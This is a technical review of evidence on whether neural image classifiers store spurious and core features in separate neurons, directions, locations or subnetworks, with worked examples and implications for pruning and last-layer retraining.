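# Are spurious and core features stored separately inside neural networks? Evidence across architectures and its consequences for pruning and editing

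## Spurious features, core features and four meanings of "stored separately"

A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property of an input that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but does not determine it. A core feature determines the label and keeps predicting it when the data change. The usual example is a neural network that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds also show water, so the network can score well by responding to the background, the bird, or both. Standard training (empirical risk minimisation) only lowers the average loss over the training set, so it does not favour using the bird over the background.

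Shortcuts of this kind also appear where the stakes are higher. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from metal tokens that differed between hospitals. Anyone who wants to remove such a shortcut from a trained network would want to know where it is stored. If the network stores spurious and core features in different parts, they are disentangled, and removing one might leave the other intact. If the same parts store both, they are entangled, and removing one will probably damage the other. But "parts" can mean several things, and much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from researchers using the word differently.

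### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy on ordinary test images hides a model's reliance on a shortcut, because the shortcut gives the right answer on most of those images. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute. The bird task has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. The background predicts the correct label in the two large (majority) groups and the wrong label in the two small (minority) groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

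Average and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, on the bird task. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group.

In group-balanced data, the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label, for instance because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Such data serve as both a test set and a control. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, held the training set size fixed and varied only the share of birds on the "wrong" background. At a share of 50%, a ResNet-18 (the 18-layer version) classified 84% of waterbirds on land correctly. This fell to 46% at a share of 5% and to 22% at zero. Meanwhile, accuracy on waterbirds on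 water rose from 83% to 94%.

The network still learns about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on the skewed data, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with uniform grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network has therefore learned the core feature as well as the spurious one, which raises the question of how it stores the two.

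### Three datasets

Three datasets recur in the evidence, and they differ in ways that affect what a result on each can establish.

Waterbirds is the bird task above. Sagawa and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another, with 95% of each class on its matching background. The training set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each class appears equally often on land and water. Accuracy figures are safer to compare within a study than across studies. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average by the skewed proportions of the training set, while Le and colleagues count every image of the balanced test set once. This is one reason Sagawa and colleagues report an average of 97.3% for a ResNet-50 and Le and colleagues report 88%. Worst-group accuracy for that architecture at the 95% setting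 also varies, from 60.0% (Sagawa) to 63% (Le) to 73.8% (Kirichenko).

ISIC is a public archive of skin-lesion photographs with a naturally occurring shortcut, a bright colour patch beside the lesion in some benign images. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) explains that the patches come from a study of moles in children. In the version that Le and colleagues use, 5,526 of 11,840 benign training images have a patch and none of the 1,571 malignant ones do. Every training image with a patch is therefore benign, while the absence of a patch only raises the chance of malignancy from about 12% to about 20%. Because the archive has no malignant images with a patch, Le and colleagues created this fourth group for testing by inserting patches into malignant images. Other work, such as *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*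 (2023), uses only the three natural groups and so never tests the case in which the patch suggests the wrong diagnosis.

The patch explains only part of the low scores on that fourth group. A ResNet-18 in the study by Le and colleagues correctly classified 37% of malignant images with a patch, but only 57% of those without one. The patch accounts for the 20-point difference, and the rest of the shortfall is because the network is poor at finding cancer. The archive also contains other artefacts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that rulers correlate with melanoma (r = 0.18) and red colouring with benign moles (r = 0.22), and *CAMEO* (2026) adds the tone of the healthy skin around the lesion. A network that doesn't use the patch as a shortcut may still use several others.

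Each Dominoes image is artificial, with a handwritten digit from MNIST stacked on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, paired every 0 with an automobile and every 1 with a truck, and found that trained networks relied on the digit alone. Both halves predict the label perfectly in that design, so the digit counts as spurious only because of how the test images are chosen later. Kirichenko and colleagues added weaker versions, in which the digit matches the label in 99% or 95% of training images. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, use all ten CIFAR classes instead of two. Dominoes is useful because the experimenter always knows where each feature is and can swap one half without changing the other. This separation also makes it less realistic, because a shortcut in a real photograph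 rarely occupies its own half of the image.

### What there is to look inside

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter of a layer produces one channel, and the grid of activations that a channel produces over image locations is its feature map. The final convolutional layer of the ResNet-18 in Chew and Wang's experiments gives 512 such maps. The network then reduces each map to a single number by global average pooling. If A[j, y, x] is the activation of channel j at row y and column x of a map with H rows and W columns, the pooled value is

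h[j] = (1 / HW) × Σ A[j, y, x], summed over all y and x.

The resulting 512 numbers form the penultimate layer. For each label, a linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Below, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, and the layer is the penultimate one unless otherwise noted.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. These patches are unrelated to the colour patches in ISIC. An attention head computes, for every patch, how much information to take from every other patch. ViT-B/16, the transformer that Le and colleagues study most closely, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The layers also process one extra vector, the summary or CLS token (short for "classification"), which corresponds to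 no place in the image and collects information from the patches through the same heads. In the standard design, the classifier uses only the final state of this token, so the transformer's penultimate neurons are the coordinates of that final state.

### Four senses of separation

The simplest sense is separation by neuron, in which some neurons respond to the spurious feature, others to the core feature, and few or none to both. A neuron that responds to both is called a mixed neuron. Le and colleagues look for separate neurons with a neuron spurious score, which is the fraction (0 to 1) of a neuron's highlighted image region that falls on the spurious region.

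A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, treated as one axis of the representation. Separation by direction requires one direction that changes with the core feature but not the spurious feature, and another that does the reverse. Clean separation by neuron implies separation by direction, since a single neuron is a direction with all its weight on that neuron. However, features can be separated by direction without being cleanly separated by neuron.

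Separation by image location concerns the feature maps before pooling. One channel may respond to both the beak in the middle of the picture and the waves at its edge, but to only one of them at any given location. Pooling then adds the responses from the bird's locations to those from the background's, so h[j] in the formula above contains only the total. A network can therefore be separate by location but mixed by neuron. This kind of separation is harder to define in a transformer, because after a few layers the vector at one patch contains information from other patches.

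The last sense, separation by subnetwork or component, concerns the computation rather than its output. A subnetwork is what remains of a trained network after some of its weights are set to zero, and a component is a smaller unit such as an attention head. Features are separate in this sense if one set of weights computes the spurious feature and another computes the core feature, so that an ablation (removing a component or replacing its output with a constant) eliminates one feature and leaves the other intact. Two features can have separate neurons at the end of a network and still share all of its early layers, including the edge detectors needed for both beaks and waves.

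The most common evidence that a network has learned both features is much weaker than any of these. The researcher freezes the network and fits one linear classifier to its penultimate neurons to predict the core feature, and another to predict the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for the core feature on Dominoes. With the digit matching the label in 99% or 95% of training images, they could decode the core half of the image almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. In some variants, decoding worked even when the original classifier got every image in its worst group wrong. They had to fit the decoder on group-balanced data, because on skewed data a decoder for the bird could rely on the background instead.

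High decoding accuracy shows that the information is present and that a flat boundary can divide the classes. It cannot show separation by location, because the decoder receives only the pooled vector. It cannot show separation by subnetwork either, because two quite different sets of weights can produce the same vector. A two-neuron example illustrates the problem for neurons and directions.

### Two mixed neurons

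Let c be the core signal, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and s the spurious signal, +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose the penultimate layer has two neurons, z1 = c + s and z2 = c − s.

| Group | c | s | z1 | z2 | (z1 + z2)/2 | (z1 − z2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
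| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both neurons mix the two features equally. Chew and Wang measure mixing with the core effect percentage. They swap the core and spurious parts of the input separately, then calculate the core swap's share of the total change in the output. Flipping c changes z1 by 2, and so does flipping s, so the core effect percentage of z1 is 50%. The same holds for z2. Yet (z1 + z2)/2 equals c exactly, and (z1 − z2)/2 equals s, so the core effect percentage along the first of these directions is 100%. The features are perfectly separate by direction, but inspecting neurons one at a time would not reveal this.

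Deleting either neuron works badly here. Deleting z1 leaves only z2, which is zero for every bird on its usual background, and deleting z2 leaves only z1, which is zero for every bird on the unusual one. But a classifier that gives both neurons equal weight ignores the background completely.

A linear decoder reads both c and s from these two neurons without error, so perfect decoding does not show that the features are separated by neuron. It does not show that they are separated by direction either. Suppose the neurons are instead z1 = 2c + cs and z2 = 2s + cs, where the product cs is +1 when bird and background match and −1 when they do not. Decoding is still perfect, because the sign of z1 gives c and the sign of z2 gives s in all four groups. But no weighted combination of the two neurons depends on c alone, since removing s requires giving z2 zero weight, which leaves the cs term in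 z1. The decoder's score for c therefore shifts with the background even though the predicted label is always correct.

How much of this interaction real networks contain is an empirical question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds, the classifier's score for a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests there is little interaction in the final output, but it doesn't show the same for the layer beneath it.

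### Three views

One view is that training builds separate neurons for spurious and core features, with separate subnetworks feeding them. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, argue for this view using small networks trained on artificial data, in which they observed individual neurons specialize in one feature or the other. They also report signs of the same separation in image tasks. They acknowledge that they have not proved that the two subnetworks stay disjoint, and that their data already keep the two features in separate inputs.

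Chew and Wang think that a single neuron typically carries both spurious and core features. On their account, the feature maps of a convolutional network mix the two within each channel but keep them separate by location, and global average pooling removes that separation before the classifier can use it.

The third view is that the features separate along directions rather than by neuron. Among these studies, Le and colleagues come closest to this view but don't fully hold it. They find only partial separation by neuron, and they suspect that a classifier's robustness depends more on how it combines its neurons than on which ones it keeps.

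The views disagree partly about how many neurons are mixed. The first predicts few, the other two predict many, and the number may depend on the architecture.

The sharper dispute is between the second and third views, over what pooling destroys. Averaging is a linear operation. If channels differ in their ratio of core to spurious signal, the core signal may be as recoverable from 512 averages as from z1 and z2, and mixed neurons would be no great obstacle. If the two signals interact or the ratios hardly differ, pooling loses information that no choice of classifier weights can recover. Last-layer retraining, which freezes the rest of the network and refits only the classifier on group-balanced data, bears directly on this dispute, but proponents of all three views have an explanation for why it helps.

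The views also imply different repairs. If the features occupy separate neurons, pruning the spurious ones should do little harm. On Chew and Wang's account, pruning will damage the core feature too, and the repair is to change the pooling. If the features lie along separate directions, pruning is the wrong tool, and erasing a single direction should remove the shortcut while leaving the bird recognisable.

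## The case that networks build separate parts for spurious and core features

Qiu and colleagues make the fullest case that neurons specialise in one feature and stay specialised. They start with artificial data, where they can tell directly from a neuron's weights which feature it uses, then look for the same pattern in image classifiers.

### Data with adjustable difficulty

Each input in the artificial data is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The core feature, f_c, is a function of c of these numbers, and the spurious feature, f_s, is a function of s other numbers. The remaining numbers are noise. The label always equals f_c. The correlation strength λ is the probability that f_s matches the label in a training example, so at λ = 0.5 the spurious feature carries no information about the label. The standard version of Waterbirds corresponds to λ = 0.95.

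The functions are either parities or staircases. A parity function of degree d multiplies d inputs together. Flipping any one input flips the result, so knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict it. A staircase function of degree d adds up x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 and so on, ending with the product of all d inputs, and outputs +1 if the total is at least zero and −1 otherwise. In a staircase, x1 alone predicts the output better than chance, and learning each term helps with the next. The time a network needs to learn the function grows exponentially with degree for parities but only polynomially for staircases. Qiu and colleagues think staircases are closer to real image features, partly because the training curves look alike.

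Researchers often explain shortcuts by saying that networks learn simple features first. A feature's degree measures its simplicity, so giving f_s a lower degree than f_c makes f_s easier to learn.

### Two groups of neurons

The main experiments use a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons. Each training step uses fresh examples, so the network cannot memorise them. Each hidden neuron has one weight per input. A spurious neuron has large weights on the spurious inputs and small weights on the core inputs, and a core neuron has the reverse.

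In one experiment, the spurious and core features were parities of degree 4 and 10. In another, they were staircases of degree 7 and 14. The correlation strength was 0.9 in both, and both times the neurons split into two groups. The spurious neurons' weights on the spurious inputs rose sharply at the start of training, and almost all of these neurons stayed specialized in those inputs from then on. The neurons that had not taken part in this early rise became the core neurons, gradually developing weights on the core inputs. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the split with the weight histories of sampled neurons, not a full count, so "almost all" is approximate.

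The pattern also appeared in a four-layer network trained on staircases of degree 10 and 14. Core and spurious neurons each took most of their input from neurons of the same type in the layer below, so the features were separated by subnetwork as well as by neuron.

Neurons can split this way even when the network learns both features at once, as it did with staircases. With parities, it learned the spurious feature first and the core feature much later. The timing matters for some popular repairs, such as Just Train Twice, which trains a first network briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples that network got wrong, on the assumption that these are the minority examples. On harder staircase and Dominoes data, the overlap between the group such methods picked out and the true minority group stayed below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

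### Why the simpler feature comes first and stays

The theory covers parities in a two-layer network. In the simplest case, an untrained neuron behaves like a majority vote and switches on when more of its inputs are +1 than −1. A majority vote has a weak correlation with the product of a few inputs and a much weaker one with the product of many. Let ξ(k) be its correlation with the product of k inputs. For a suitable set of neurons, the first gradient step pulls harder on the feature inputs than on the noise inputs, and the difference is proportional to

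(λ − ½) × [ξ(s − 1) − ξ(s + 1)] for the spurious inputs, and

½ × [ξ(c − 1) − ξ(c + 1)] for the core inputs.

The size of ξ(k) shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so with degrees of 4 and 10, the pull on the spurious inputs shrinks as 1/n and the pull on the core inputs as 1/n⁴. The imperfect correlation does little to offset this difference, since λ = 0.9 lowers the factor in front only from 0.5 to 0.4.

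Next, suppose the network has learned the spurious feature and nothing else. Its best possible output under the usual logistic loss is

h_s = log(λ / (1 − λ)) × f_s.

At λ = 0.9 this is about ±2.2, which amounts to 90% confidence in the label that the spurious feature suggests.

That output weakens the signal for learning the core feature. Under this loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. Majority examples make up a share λ of the data, but the network is already nearly right about them, so each contributes only 1 − λ. Minority examples contribute λ each but make up only 1 − λ of the data. Weighted by these shares, the contributions add up to 2λ(1 − λ). Without a spurious correlation, the network would still be guessing, and every example would contribute ½. The gradient for the core feature is therefore 4λ(1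 − λ) times its normal size, which is 36% at λ = 0.9, 19% at 0.95 and 4% at 0.99.

The experiments roughly agree. Training time hardly changed until λ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Given unlimited examples, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly even at λ = 0.99. On datasets of fixed size, the delay lowered final performance.

Spurious neurons do not help with this late learning. If each of a neuron's spurious weights is larger than all its core weights put together, the proof treats the neuron as switched on or off by the spurious inputs alone. A single core input is not correlated with the core parity or with whether this neuron is on, so its effects on the gradient cancel out across examples. The neuron's core weights therefore have zero gradient, and the core feature has to develop in other neurons. Qiu and colleagues add that a small network may run out of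 free neurons and never learn the core feature.

The spurious neurons also keep their influence on the output. Suppose the core part of the network outputs γ_c × f_c and the spurious part outputs γ_s × f_s. The two reinforce each other on majority examples and oppose each other on minority ones, so the loss is

L = −λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s),

where φ turns a score into a probability. For any fixed γ_c, the value of γ_s that minimises this loss is above zero. At λ = 0.9 it starts at 2.2 when γ_c is zero and falls towards 1.1 as γ_c grows. (Qiu and colleagues write that γ_s goes to zero in the limit, but minimising their formula gives ½ log(λ / (1 − λ)), which makes their point stronger.) The spurious part matters less and less relative to the core part, but lowering the loss never requires removing it. In the experiments, networks trained at high λ kept the spurious feature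 even with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. At a λ of about 0.6 they gradually lost it.

If the groups are separate, refitting the last layer on group-balanced data should switch off the spurious neurons and leave the core ones in use. In the parity experiment, refitting reduced the average last-layer weight from 1.53 to 0.57 for core neurons and from 0.97 to 0.01 for spurious neurons. In the staircase experiment, the core average fell from 1.38 to 0.17 and the spurious average from 0.77 to 0.01. The ratio of core to spurious weight rose from below 2 in both experiments to about 57 and 17, though the later ratios are imprecise because the spurious averages are rounded to 0.01. Refitting on the original skewed data left the spurious averages higher, at 0.16 and 0.08. In these small networks, last-layer retraining works by reducing the weights on a separate group of neurons, but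 researchers dispute whether the same explanation holds for image classifiers.

### What the theory leaves open

Much of this theory assumes that the spurious and core parts are separate and doesn't explain why. The results on slow core learning and on lasting spurious weights both start from a network that is already the sum of a spurious part and a core part. Only the result about zero gradients bears on whether the parts stay separate, and it prevents spurious neurons from acquiring core weights but not core neurons from acquiring spurious ones. Qiu and colleagues say that proving lasting disjointness looks especially hard.

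The zero-gradient argument also depends on parity, where no single core input is useful on its own. In a staircase, the input x1 is useful on its own, so the proof doesn't rule out a spurious neuron picking up some weight on x1. The neurons did split in the staircase experiments, but the evidence for that case is only experimental, and staircases are supposed to be the more realistic case.

The artificial data is a bigger problem. Each input belongs to at most one feature, so no first-layer weight can serve both. By contrast, a convolutional network applies the same filters across a whole photograph, so a filter that responds to fine stripes will respond to both feathers and ripples. Even the two halves of a Dominoes image share the same first-layer weights. Text can mix the features even more closely. Qiu and colleagues cite CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity,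 where removing one negative word can change the meaning of the whole sentence.

### Counting shared neurons in image classifiers

The penultimate neurons of an image classifier don't have separate input weights for birds and water, so Qiu and colleagues used an indirect test. They fitted a linear decoder for each feature to the penultimate layer of a trained ResNet-50, then counted the neurons whose weights exceeded a threshold in each decoder and in both. They set the weights of the shared neurons to zero and measured how well each decoder still worked. They ran this test on Waterbirds, Dominoes and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the spurious feature for hair colour is usually gender.

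| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Shared | Shared by chance | Core score, with → without shared | Spurious score, with → without shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 | 0.834 → 0.779 | 0.826 → 0.816 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 | 0.804 → 0.800 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 | 0.814 → 0.792 | 0.578 → 0.542 |

The scores are correlations, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect fit. For a task with two balanced classes, a score of 0.834 corresponds to 91.7% accuracy, and 0.779 to 89.0%. Removing the shared neurons lowers the score only slightly, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that the network has separated the two features, at least in its last layer.

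The overlaps are about as small as chance would produce. The penultimate layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, and two random draws of 135 and 72 neurons from a layer of that size would share 135 × 72 / 2,048, or 4.7, on average. The table lists this chance value for each dataset, and every observed overlap is slightly above it. So a neuron that is useful for predicting the bird is about as likely as any other to be useful for predicting the background. The counts rule out extreme entanglement, in which the network relies on the same small set of neurons for both features, but they don't show that it stores the features separately.

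A decoder's weights also measure something other than what a neuron responds to. Let c and s again be +1 or −1 for the bird and the background, and take four neurons:

z1 = 2c + s, z2 = 2c − s, z3 = 2s + c, z4 = 2s − c.

All four neurons are mixed. Swapping the bird accounts for 67% of the total change in z1 and z2, and for 33% in z3 and z4. The smallest weights that recover c exactly are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and the smallest that recover s are 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.15, the test would classify two neurons as core, two as spurious and none as shared, so deleting the shared neurons would change nothing. A layer can therefore have few shared large weights even when every neuron in it is mixed.

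The threshold also matters, because a lower value would put more neurons in both groups. It was 0.01 for Waterbirds and CelebA and 0.05 for Dominoes. Qiu and colleagues count 1,622 active neurons in the Waterbirds network before refitting, and only about 200 fall into either group.

It is also unclear whether the training that the theory describes produced any separation in this network. Qiu and colleagues note that a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from random weights fails to learn the birds at all. The network in the table can predict them well, so it must have started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Such a network has neurons for birds and for water before training on the skewed data begins, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that the two may be disentangled "from the outset". The network may therefore not have gone through the stages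 in the theory, where spurious neurons grow early and core neurons grow later in the leftover space.

Chew and Wang's core effect percentage is a more direct test for mixed neurons.

### Neurons labelled by people

Researchers were treating single neurons as detectors of single features before this theory appeared. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, did so to search for shortcuts in ImageNet. They used a robust ResNet-50, meaning one trained on images with small alterations designed to mislead it. Earlier work had found that neurons in the penultimate layer of such networks often correspond to things people can recognise.

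For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi picked the five neurons that contributed most to the class score. They measured contribution as the neuron's average activation on images the network assigned to the class, multiplied by its last-layer weight for that class. For each pairing of neuron and class, five online workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the active region, and versions of the images altered to activate the neuron even more. The workers judged whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 1,000 of the 1,160 pairings were core and 160 were spurious. At least one neuron was spurious in 93 classes, and all five were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

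The labels generalized well to further images. For each spurious pairing, other workers compared heatmaps from the highest- and lowest-ranked of 65 strongly activating images, and in 152 of 160 cases most workers saw the same focus in both. The labels also predicted the behaviour of an ordinary ResNet-50, which classified 95.4% of drakes correctly. Adding noise to any spurious region for that class, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

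This is weak evidence for separate neurons, though, because the questionnaire had no option for a neuron that responds to both the object and its surroundings. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. They took the wires to be the focus because the altered image emphasised them, but a neuron that responds to both could produce the same heatmap. The images were also the ones that activated each neuron most, where its strongest trigger dominates and weaker ones are hard to see.

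In a follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and reported 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairings. This time they checked the heatmaps on sets of 260 images, and the focus stayed the same for 96% of the core pairings but only 87% of the spurious ones. They also found that a spurious neuron's heatmap could cover much of the object, so for their accuracy tests they counted everything outside the core region as spurious instead of using those heatmaps. Both findings could be explained by blurry heatmaps or by neurons that respond partly to the object.

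The follow-up also complicates the idea of a "spurious neuron", because in a network with many classes, a neuron that responds to a single feature can be spurious for some classes and core for others. One neuron in the robust network seems to respond to mountains. The workers labelled it spurious for alpine ibexes, marmots and skis, but core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes. Most of this literature uses two-class tasks, which hide this dependence on class.

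Spurious features are not always harmful, either. Singla and colleagues took the 324 classes with at least one core and one spurious neuron, and compared the images that the robust network correctly assigned to each class with those it wrongly assigned to it. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher spurious activations and lower core activations, so the spurious feature was causing the errors. For example, the network mistook a fireboat for an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious feature helped the network tell true members from false ones. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but it helped the network recognise one that lay mostly outside the picture. They warn that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences. Deleting the mountain neuron to improve the recognition of marmots, for instance,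 would also remove a core feature of volcanoes.

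## The case that single neurons carry both, and the part played by pooling

In Chew and Wang's experiments, the typical channel of a convolutional network responded to both the spurious and the core feature. Theorists have proposed several reasons why training might produce such channels. Some would apply to any two features, and others only to features that usually occur together.

### Too few neurons

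A network may have to represent more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can do this if each feature is usually absent, and called the arrangement superposition. The simplest case stores two features, x1 and x2, in one number, h = x1 − x2. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers x1 as ReLU(h) and x2 as ReLU(−h). The recovery is exact when at most one feature is present and fails when both are. If each is present independently in 5% of inputs, both are present in only 0.25%, so the network can store a second feature with only rare errors.

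Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstruct the original list. With five features and two numbers, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

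These networks have no activation function on the compressed layer, so rotating the layer would not change the output, and it makes little sense to ask what a single neuron does. A second version of the experiment added a ReLU there, with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present in at least half the inputs, every neuron was dedicated to one feature. When each was present in 20–50% of inputs, three neurons stayed dedicated and the other two shared three features. At 5–8%, all five neurons carried more than one feature. These thresholds shouldn't be taken literally for image classifiers, because Elhage and colleagues show the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting and warn that this network gains nothing from its hidden ReLU.

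A shortage of neurons is unlikely to explain why single neurons carry both features in the bird task. The penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 neurons, and the task has only two kinds of bird and two kinds of background. Dominoes has ten objects and ten digits, which makes 20 features if each counts as one. The network could still have too few neurons if it represents hundreds of finer features, such as wheels, wings and pen strokes.

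### Features that occur together

Spurious and core features are correlated by definition, so they at first seem poor candidates for sharing a single number. Storing two features as x1 − x2 fails only when both are present, but waterbirds usually appear with water. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, networks with enough room placed correlated features at right angles. With less room, they placed them in similar directions. With too little room even for that, they merged the pair into (x1 + x2)/√2 and dropped the difference, (x1 − x2)/√2. Even when a network had to compress two sets of ten correlated features into ten numbers, the features within each set stayed nearly at right angles, and the overlaps fell between the sets.

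Merging would be the worst outcome for a bird classifier. Let c and s again be +1 or −1 for the bird and the background, and let them agree in 95% of images. Then (c + s)/√2 has a variance of 1.9 and (c − s)/√2 has 0.1. Dropping the difference loses only 5% of the total variance, but c + s is zero for both a waterbird on land and a landbird on water, so the network couldn't tell the minority groups apart. Real classifiers don't seem to go this far, since Kirichenko and colleagues could still decode the core feature from networks trained on skewed data.

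Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that overlap between correlated features can be useful in itself. They trained a similar compressing network on records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the network raises its estimate for one word when the other is present, and the estimate is usually right. Overlap also allows smaller weights. In the idealised case, a network that keeps d features apart and filters out the interference needs a total squared weight of about d, while one that exploits the correlations needs only about m, the size of the compressed layer. In line with this, related words clustered when the compressed layer had 200 numbers. The clusters faded at 800 but came back when training penalised large weights.

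Prieto and colleagues note that the overlap helps less when correlations in the test data differ from those in training. Minority groups are an extreme case. Water strengthens the waterbird signal, which is correct for most training images but wrong for a landbird on water.

Their networks had to reconstruct every word. A classifier is under even less pressure to keep the two features apart, since it only has to output the label and both features predict it. On skewed Dominoes data, a neuron that responds to both automobiles and the digit that accompanies them would help predict the label in 95% of training images.

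### Mixing with neurons to spare

Neurons can be mixed even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. In the earlier example of z1 = c + s and z2 = c − s, two neurons carry two features and both are mixed. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random initialisation happens to favour several features in one neuron, and some kinds of regularisation or noise keep them there, even though every feature could have had its own neuron. Shi and colleagues conclude that mixed responses alone do not reveal their cause.

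A third mechanism requires neither a shortage nor a correlation. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs contain core features, which change sign with the label, and background features, which take values between 0 and 1 regardless of the label. They proved that a sizeable share of the neurons acquires substantial weight on both kinds, even though all the features are orthogonal in the input.

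The reason is that a ReLU neuron learns only from examples that switch it on. Early in training, a neuron comes to switch on mostly for one class. Examples of that class push its weights towards whatever they contain, background included, and examples of the other class push the weights away. Suppose a background feature averages 0.5 in both classes, and the neuron switches on for 90% of one class and 10% of the other. With equal classes, the net push towards the background is proportional to

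½ × 0.9 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Without the ReLU, both classes would contribute fully and their pushes would cancel. Zhang and colleagues also proved that linear networks learn almost none of the background in this setting.

This seems to contradict the result by Qiu and colleagues, also for two-layer networks, that spurious neurons get no gradient towards the core inputs. The data probably explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues use inputs that are +1 or −1 and average zero, so a neuron's preference for one class produces no steady push towards any single input. Zhang and colleagues use background values that are never negative during training. Activations inside an image classifier are also rarely negative, because most layers end in a ReLU, so the setting Zhang and colleagues use is the closer match in this respect.

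This mixing also does more damage than the z1 and z2 example suggests. The neuron adds core and background together before applying the ReLU, so an unfamiliar background can push the sum below zero and switch the neuron off. Its core signal then disappears too, and reweighting the neuron can't restore it. The evidence for this in deep networks is mostly visual. For instance, Zhang and colleagues padded CIFAR-10 images with red pixels unrelated to the label, and visualisations of a ResNet's learned features were visibly tinted.

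### Swapping one part at a time

Chew and Wang measured the mixing directly with the core effect percentage. For an input x and some output f of the network, the two swaps have the effects

E_core(x) = Σ |f(x) − f(x with its core part replaced)|,

E_spu(x) = Σ |f(x) − f(x with its spurious part replaced)|,

where the replacement parts come from another image and each sum runs over all the numbers in f. The percentage is the average of E_core / (E_core + E_spu) over many inputs, times 100. The output f can be the activation at one location, a whole feature map, a pooled value or the final prediction.

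The choice of f makes a large difference. In a hypothetical feature map with four locations, the top two lie over the digit of a Dominoes image and the bottom two over the object.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Digit replaced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Object replaced | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
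| Core effect percentage | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Each location responds to only one half of the image. The average falls by 0.15 after either swap, so its core effect percentage is 50%. The whole map also scores 50%, because the changes at its four locations total 0.6 for each swap.

The ResNet-18 that Chew and Wang trained on Dominoes from random weights behaved much like this. Its 43,960 training images showed each of the ten objects 4,180 times with its usual digit and 24 times with each of the other nine. The 512 whole feature maps clustered around 50%, while single locations often lay close to 0% or 100%. After global average pooling, the neurons were mixed. A location in the final maps of a ResNet-18 can in principle receive information from the whole of such a small image, so the single locations could have been mixed too.

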